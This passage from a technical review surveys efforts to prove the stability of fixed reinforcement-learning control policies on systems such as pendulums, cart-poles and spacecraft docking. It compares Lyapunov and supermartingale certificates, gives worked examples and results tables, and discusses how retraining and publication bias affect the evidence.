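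The test certified the whole ball for ten of these policies and nearly all of it for the eleventh. Dividing six coordinates just as finely would take about 10²⁵ boxes. For the other three tasks, the test relied on samples and searches, which can miss violations.

For the eleventh policy, the samples and both searches missed a small violation in both quadratic regions. The policy has a second fixed point inside the ball, 154.5 degrees from the goal. The learned region stops before this point, but the quadratic regions extend about 0.0005 degrees past it, so they contain a state that never reaches the goal.

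A missed violation can also change the result substantially. For one PPO policy for poses in space, the first search found a region containing 60.5 percent of training starts. Another search with a different setting found two violations at the edge of the ball, which reduced the region to 52.5 percent.

The choice of test states also matters. The researchers evaluated 94 loops, including those with actuator errors, and every sampled training start in the ball converged on all of them. When they sampled the ball uniformly instead, up to 0.64 percent of states failed to converge on 25 of the loops. None of the states that failed lay in a certified region.

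The paper's theorem does not close this gap. It limits the error in V to 0.005 throughout the region, where the accumulated cost often reaches 40 or more. At a value of 40, a 1 percent error is 0.4, or 80 times the limit. The median errors of networks trained on their own loop ranged from 0.05 to 6.7 percent, and Tariq and colleagues say that no trained candidate is known to meet the requirement.

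Two policies also ran on simulated vehicles with mass and inertia, a small satellite and an underwater robot. None of 200 runs on either vehicle left its estimated region. However, a conventional controller carried out each displacement and was tuned to bring the vehicle to rest before the next one, which came every 15.7 seconds on the satellite and every 2 seconds on the robot. This largely recreated the momentum-free motion that the policies had trained on. The simulations included no outside disturbances. A policy that commands forces or torques directly would need a certificate that includes velocity as well as pose.

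## What have other attempts on trained policies found?

The 48 policies controlled bodies without momentum, and Tariq and colleagues gave formal proofs only where the state was a single angle. Other researchers have worked on pendulums, a cart with a pole and a docking spacecraft. Some say they verify a trained policy, but they change the policy during the search.

### Certificates that hold at every sampled state

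Long and colleagues kept their policies fixed and used two standard tasks: swinging up a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, and swinging up a pole on a cart. The training algorithms were PPO, SAC and TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model. For each policy they trained a multi-step certificate, which lets V rise temporarily as long as a weighted average of its next M values is at least 2 percent below its current value. Training a certificate took about 40 minutes for the pendulum, with M = 15, and about 4 hours for the cart-pole, with M = 20.

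The condition held at all 10,000 sampled pendulum states for all three algorithms, and at all 1,000,000 sampled cart-pole states for SAC and TD-MPC. The published results omit the PPO policy for the cart-pole because it failed to stabilize the system from some starting states. If the samples were independent and uniform, then with 95 percent confidence the condition fails in less than 0.03 percent of the pendulum's state space and less than 0.0003 percent of the cart-pole's.

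For the PPO and SAC policies, the condition cannot hold at every state. These policies receive the sine and cosine of the angle, so their actions vary continuously around the full circle, and the obstacle described earlier for rotations applies. If such a policy keeps the pendulum near upright once it arrives, there must be other states from which it never arrives. But if the condition held everywhere outside the excluded ball around the goal, every trajectory would reach that ball. Random samples can easily miss the states where the condition fails if they form a small set.

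The excluded ball is also large for the cart-pole. With a radius of 0.5, it includes a motionless pole tilted by up to about 29 degrees, while the pendulum's ball, with a radius of 0.05, includes tilts of only up to about 3 degrees.

Long and colleagues gave no formal proof for the fixed policies. They write that existing tools struggle to verify a neural policy together with a learned certificate and weights that depend on the state. They argue for the multi-step condition on the grounds that an ordinary Lyapunov function is hard to find for a learned policy. But the only neural controllers they used to compare it with the ordinary condition were ones they trained jointly with V.

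In that comparison, alpha-beta-CROWN verified every case. Extending the condition from one step to three roughly doubled the certified area for a pendulum, from 42.9 to 89.6, but enlarged the region by only about 10 percent for a path-following vehicle and a drone. These controllers were small, with eight units per layer. The pendulum's motor could exert about eight times the largest torque from gravity, so it could lift the pendulum without swinging it first. It is unclear whether the fixed swing-up policies needed the multi-step condition.

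### Proofs for fixed policies in noisy systems

Formal proofs for fixed policies do exist. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, certified two PPO policies on systems with random disturbances. Constant noise keeps pushing the state away from the goal, so they replace the goal with a target region around it. Their certificate, a ranking supermartingale, is a continuous function V that is never negative and satisfies

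E[V(next state)] ≤ V(x) − ε

at every state x outside the target region. Here E is the average over the noise and ε is a fixed positive number. V may rise after an unlucky disturbance, but it cannot keep falling by ε on average without becoming negative. The state therefore reaches the target region with probability 1, after at most V(x)/ε steps on average.

Adding noise to the halving system gives a simple example:

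x+ = 0.5x + w

Suppose w averages zero and never exceeds 0.01 in size, and the target region is |x| ≤ 0.1. Outside this region, the noise is too small to change the sign of the next state, so the expected next value of V = |x| is exactly half its current value, and V falls by more than 0.05 per step on average. If the state starts at 1, the theorem guarantees that it reaches the region within 20 steps on average, and it actually does so after four.

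As with reach-while-avoid certificates, no condition applies inside the target region. The proof of stability instead assumes that the state stays in this region after entering it. Lechner and colleagues also assume that no step leaves the state space under study.

The first system was linear, with two state variables and a limited action, and the second was a pendulum with noise on its angle and velocity. Each policy had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. The search took 559 seconds for the linear system and 176 seconds for the pendulum. It covered the states with |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.5, and the target region was |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 0.2, so the pendulum started at most 29 degrees from upright and only had to come within about 11 degrees of it.

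The researchers also prepared the policies for the proof by penalizing steepness during PPO training. Like Richards and colleagues, they check V on a grid. If every state lies within τ of a grid point, the expected value of V must fall by more than τK at each grid point, where

K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1)

and L_V, L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of V, the dynamics and the policy. Suppose L_V and L_f are both 1, and τ is 0.002, the value used for the linear system. If L_π is 8, V must fall by more than 0.02 at each grid point. If L_π is 1,000, V must fall by more than 2, which is impossible because V varies by at most 1 over this state space. No certificate could then pass on this grid, however stable the policy. Increasing L_V does not help, because it raises the required fall and the largest possible fall in the same proportion.

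A finer grid can compensate for a steep policy, but only in low dimensions. At τ = 0.002, a square grid for this region has about 105,000 points. With four state variables, the corresponding grid would have about 40 billion.

In *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) remove the assumption that the state cannot leave the target region. Their method trains a policy and a certificate together. They write that it can also check a given policy, as long as the policy is Lipschitz continuous, but they emphasize its experimental success in learning new policies.

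### Does it help to let the policy change?

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) tested this directly in *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems*. They returned to the linear system with two state variables, trained policies with PPO for different lengths of time, and then searched for a certificate both with the policy fixed and while adjusting it together with V. The table shows how many of ten runs ended in a proof.

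| PPO iterations before the search | Policy fixed | Policy adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 6 | 7 |
| 40 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 |

Adjusting the policy raised the total from 25 to 28 out of 40. Better initial training mattered far more, and after 50 iterations the fixed policies needed no repair. The reward favored certification because the policy earned 1 at every step inside the target region and 0 elsewhere, so its only incentive was to reach that region and stay there.

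Joint training can also get stuck on a single state. In one run that began after 20 iterations, V decreased as required everywhere except at one state in a corner. Žikelić and colleagues explain that fixing that state would have required changing both the policy and V across the whole state space, which gradient descent is unlikely to achieve. They add that an earlier joint method by Chang, Roohi and Gao also needed a good starting policy, which it took from a linear quadratic regulator.

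Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) studied a wider range of starting policies in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*. Their results show how much certification depends on the method of proof. But despite the paper's title, their learner changes the policy along with the certificate, so the results do not show whether the original policies had certificates.

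The task is to reach a goal set with probability at least ρ without entering an unsafe set. The certificate V is at most 1 at every starting state and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state, and it falls on average at each step on the way to the goal. A trajectory can only become unsafe if V rises from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − ρ), and the probability of such a rise is at most 1 − ρ.

For a guarantee of 99.9999 percent, V must reach a million at the unsafe states. If those states lie close to the starting states, V rises steeply between them, so the check needs a very fine grid. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to reach 13.8. They also compute tighter bounds on the Lipschitz constants of networks. For a small example network, the usual bound is 10 and theirs is 4, the exact value.

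On a pendulum with noise, the search with the older certificate and bounds took 721 seconds on average for a guarantee of 80 percent and failed at 90 percent, meaning that at least three of ten runs exceeded 30 minutes. With both improvements, it took 137 seconds for a guarantee of 99.9999 percent. All these searches started from policies that PPO had trained with a steepness penalty, so the gain came from the proof method rather than better initial training.

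They then started from policies trained without that penalty, using the default settings of TRPO, SAC, A2C and TQC, a relative of SAC. Each algorithm trained for 10,000, 100,000 or a million steps. On the pendulum, the search failed for five of the 12 combinations of algorithm and training length with one setting of its loss function, and for none with another. But on a harder version of the linear task, the second setting failed for SAC and TQC policies trained for a million steps, while the first succeeded. An engineer who tried only one setting could easily have mistaken a poor choice of setting for a problem with the policy.

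Badings and colleagues found that longer training tended to slow verification slightly, and they suggest that the policies may have become too specialized in maximizing reward. This is compatible with the results of Žikelić and colleagues, since a policy learns the task in the first few dozen PPO iterations and much longer training may then make it steeper. In preliminary tests on a system with four state variables, the method proved guarantees of up to 99.99 percent within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs.

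### A spacecraft controller retrained for the proof

Mandal and colleagues studied a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task with four state variables. They wanted a reach-while-avoid certificate proving that the spacecraft reaches its target without breaking a speed limit that becomes stricter as it approaches. The initial policy came from PPO, but the learner retrained it together with V whenever the verifier found a counterexample.

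Their simulations suggest why a fixed policy would probably have failed. They trained networks of seven sizes with PPO and ran each on 4,000 random trajectories. Six of the seven docked in at least 99 percent of runs, but the networks obeyed the speed limit much less reliably. Among those with two hidden layers, the share of safe runs was 30 percent with 16 units per layer, 5 percent with 32, 100 percent with 64 and 92 percent with 200. If a policy breaks the limit from one of the starting states, no certificate can cover all of them. Mandal and colleagues chose 20 units per layer, between the two sizes that usually broke the limit, to keep verification manageable.

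They also simplified the original docking benchmark by replacing its tanh units with ReLUs, reducing the hidden layers from 256 units to 20, and cutting the initial distance from 150 meters to 5. They removed two inputs that were nonlinear functions of the state and changed the reward to discourage spiral approaches.

Before settling on certificates, researchers tried simpler ways to prove that the spacecraft would dock. They looked for a property, such as a shrinking distance, that would always hold over a small number of steps. The verifier kept finding counterexamples where the spacecraft was nearly aligned with the goal along one axis and had to make elaborate maneuvers. They also divided the state space into cells and checked whether the spacecraft could circle among them forever. The cells are coarser than the real motion, so the check found apparent loops at low speeds even when the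 policy docked successfully.

Certificates worked better, but only after two further changes. Mandal and colleagues ran five searches for each of five starting squares, the smallest reaching 1 meter from the goal along each axis and the largest 5 meters. With a 12-hour limit, one of the 25 searches for an ordinary reach-while-avoid certificate succeeded. Filtering, which fixes V at constants on the goal and unsafe sets, raised this to 12 of 25. With filtering, all five searches succeeded for each of the two smallest squares, two succeeded for the 3-meter square, and none succeeded for the larger squares.

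To cover more distant starts, they chained five policies, each of which only has to bring the spacecraft into the region already certified for the next. Covering starts up to 11 meters away along each axis took a little over nine hours, counting the fastest of five runs for the earlier stages. The proof therefore applies to five retrained networks and a rule for switching between them, not to the policy that PPO produced.

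The proof has a very small margin because it only requires V to fall by 0.0000001 per step, a tenth of the violation that Gurobi, one of the solvers involved, accepts by default. Its guarantee on arrival time is also weak. V can start as high as 1 and equals −10 in the docking area, so the proof's upper limit on arrival time is at least 110 million steps. In simulation, PPO networks of similar size docked after 50 to 60 steps on average.

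### Proofs for substitutes and imitations

Another approach is to certify a simpler copy of the policy. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018) describes a decision tree that imitates a trained network and applies a single linear rule near the goal. If the resulting closed loop is polynomial, sum-of-squares optimization can find and check a Lyapunov function by writing the expressions that must be positive as sums of squares. The certificate holds only for the tree, so the original network may still have an offset or a cycle.

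The paper takes the certified region to be the overlap between the linear rule's region of attraction and the states where the tree applies that rule. This can be too large, as an earlier example shows:

x₁+ = 0.5x₁ + x₂
x₂+ = 0.5x₂

Suppose the tree applies the rule only when both variables lie between −1 and 1. The state (0.9, 0.9) moves out of this region to (1.35, 0.45), where the tree applies a different rule and the proof no longer covers the trajectory. The engineer can avoid this by using a level set of V that fits inside the region.

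Researchers have also used mixed-integer programming and matrix inequalities to certify fixed networks, but most of those networks did not come from reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues used networks that imitated model predictive control, Korda's experiment used networks with random weights, and the test by Schwan and colleagues requires a controller already known to be stable.

Imitation helps because the original controller is often stable by design, and the training data include the correct action near the goal. Reinforcement learning provides neither, so these successes are weak evidence that its policies can be certified.

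### The attempts side by side

| Study | System (state variables) | Source of the policy | Fixed during the search? | Kind of check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Pendulum (2), cart-pole (4) | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | Yes | Samples | No violations for five policies, with a sixth left out |
| Tariq and colleagues | Rotations and poses (1 to 6) | PPO, TRPO, SAC, TD3 | Yes, after subtracting the output at the goal | Formal for one variable, samples otherwise | 39 of 48 passed the stability test, with formal proofs for 11 |
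| Lechner and colleagues | Linear system (2), pendulum (2) | PPO with a steepness penalty | Yes | Formal | Both certified, assuming the state stays in the target region |
| Žikelić and colleagues | Linear system (2) | PPO | Both ways | Formal | 25 of 40 fixed, 28 of 40 adjusted |
| Badings and colleagues | Several (2 to 4) | PPO, TRPO, SAC, TQC, A2C | No | Formal | Most succeeded with two variables, and half the runs with four |
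| Mandal and colleagues | Spacecraft (4) | PPO | No | Formal | 1 of 25 without filtering, 12 of 25 with it |
| Chen and colleagues | Double integrator (2), pendulum by a wall (2) | Imitation of model predictive control | Yes | Formal | Both certified |
| Richards and colleagues | Pendulum (2) | Linear quadratic regulator | Yes | Grid | Most of the region of attraction certified |

In this table, every formal proof for a fixed policy trained by reinforcement learning is for a system with one or two state variables. The fixed policies on larger systems have passed only checks on samples.

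These results cannot show how often certification after training succeeds, because researchers rarely write up a failed search. Long and colleagues mention their failed cart-pole policy only in parentheses, and Mandal and colleagues describe their two abandoned methods in an appendix. A team whose search fails can also retrain the policy and publish the success. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, notes that certificate methods extend naturally to producing verified controllers, and that this has inspired several lines of research. The benchmarks are also biased, because researchers tend to pick systems small enough for their tools. Pendulums appear in five of the eight studies in the table, while Long and colleagues list humanoids and dexterous robot hands among the systems they have not yet tried.
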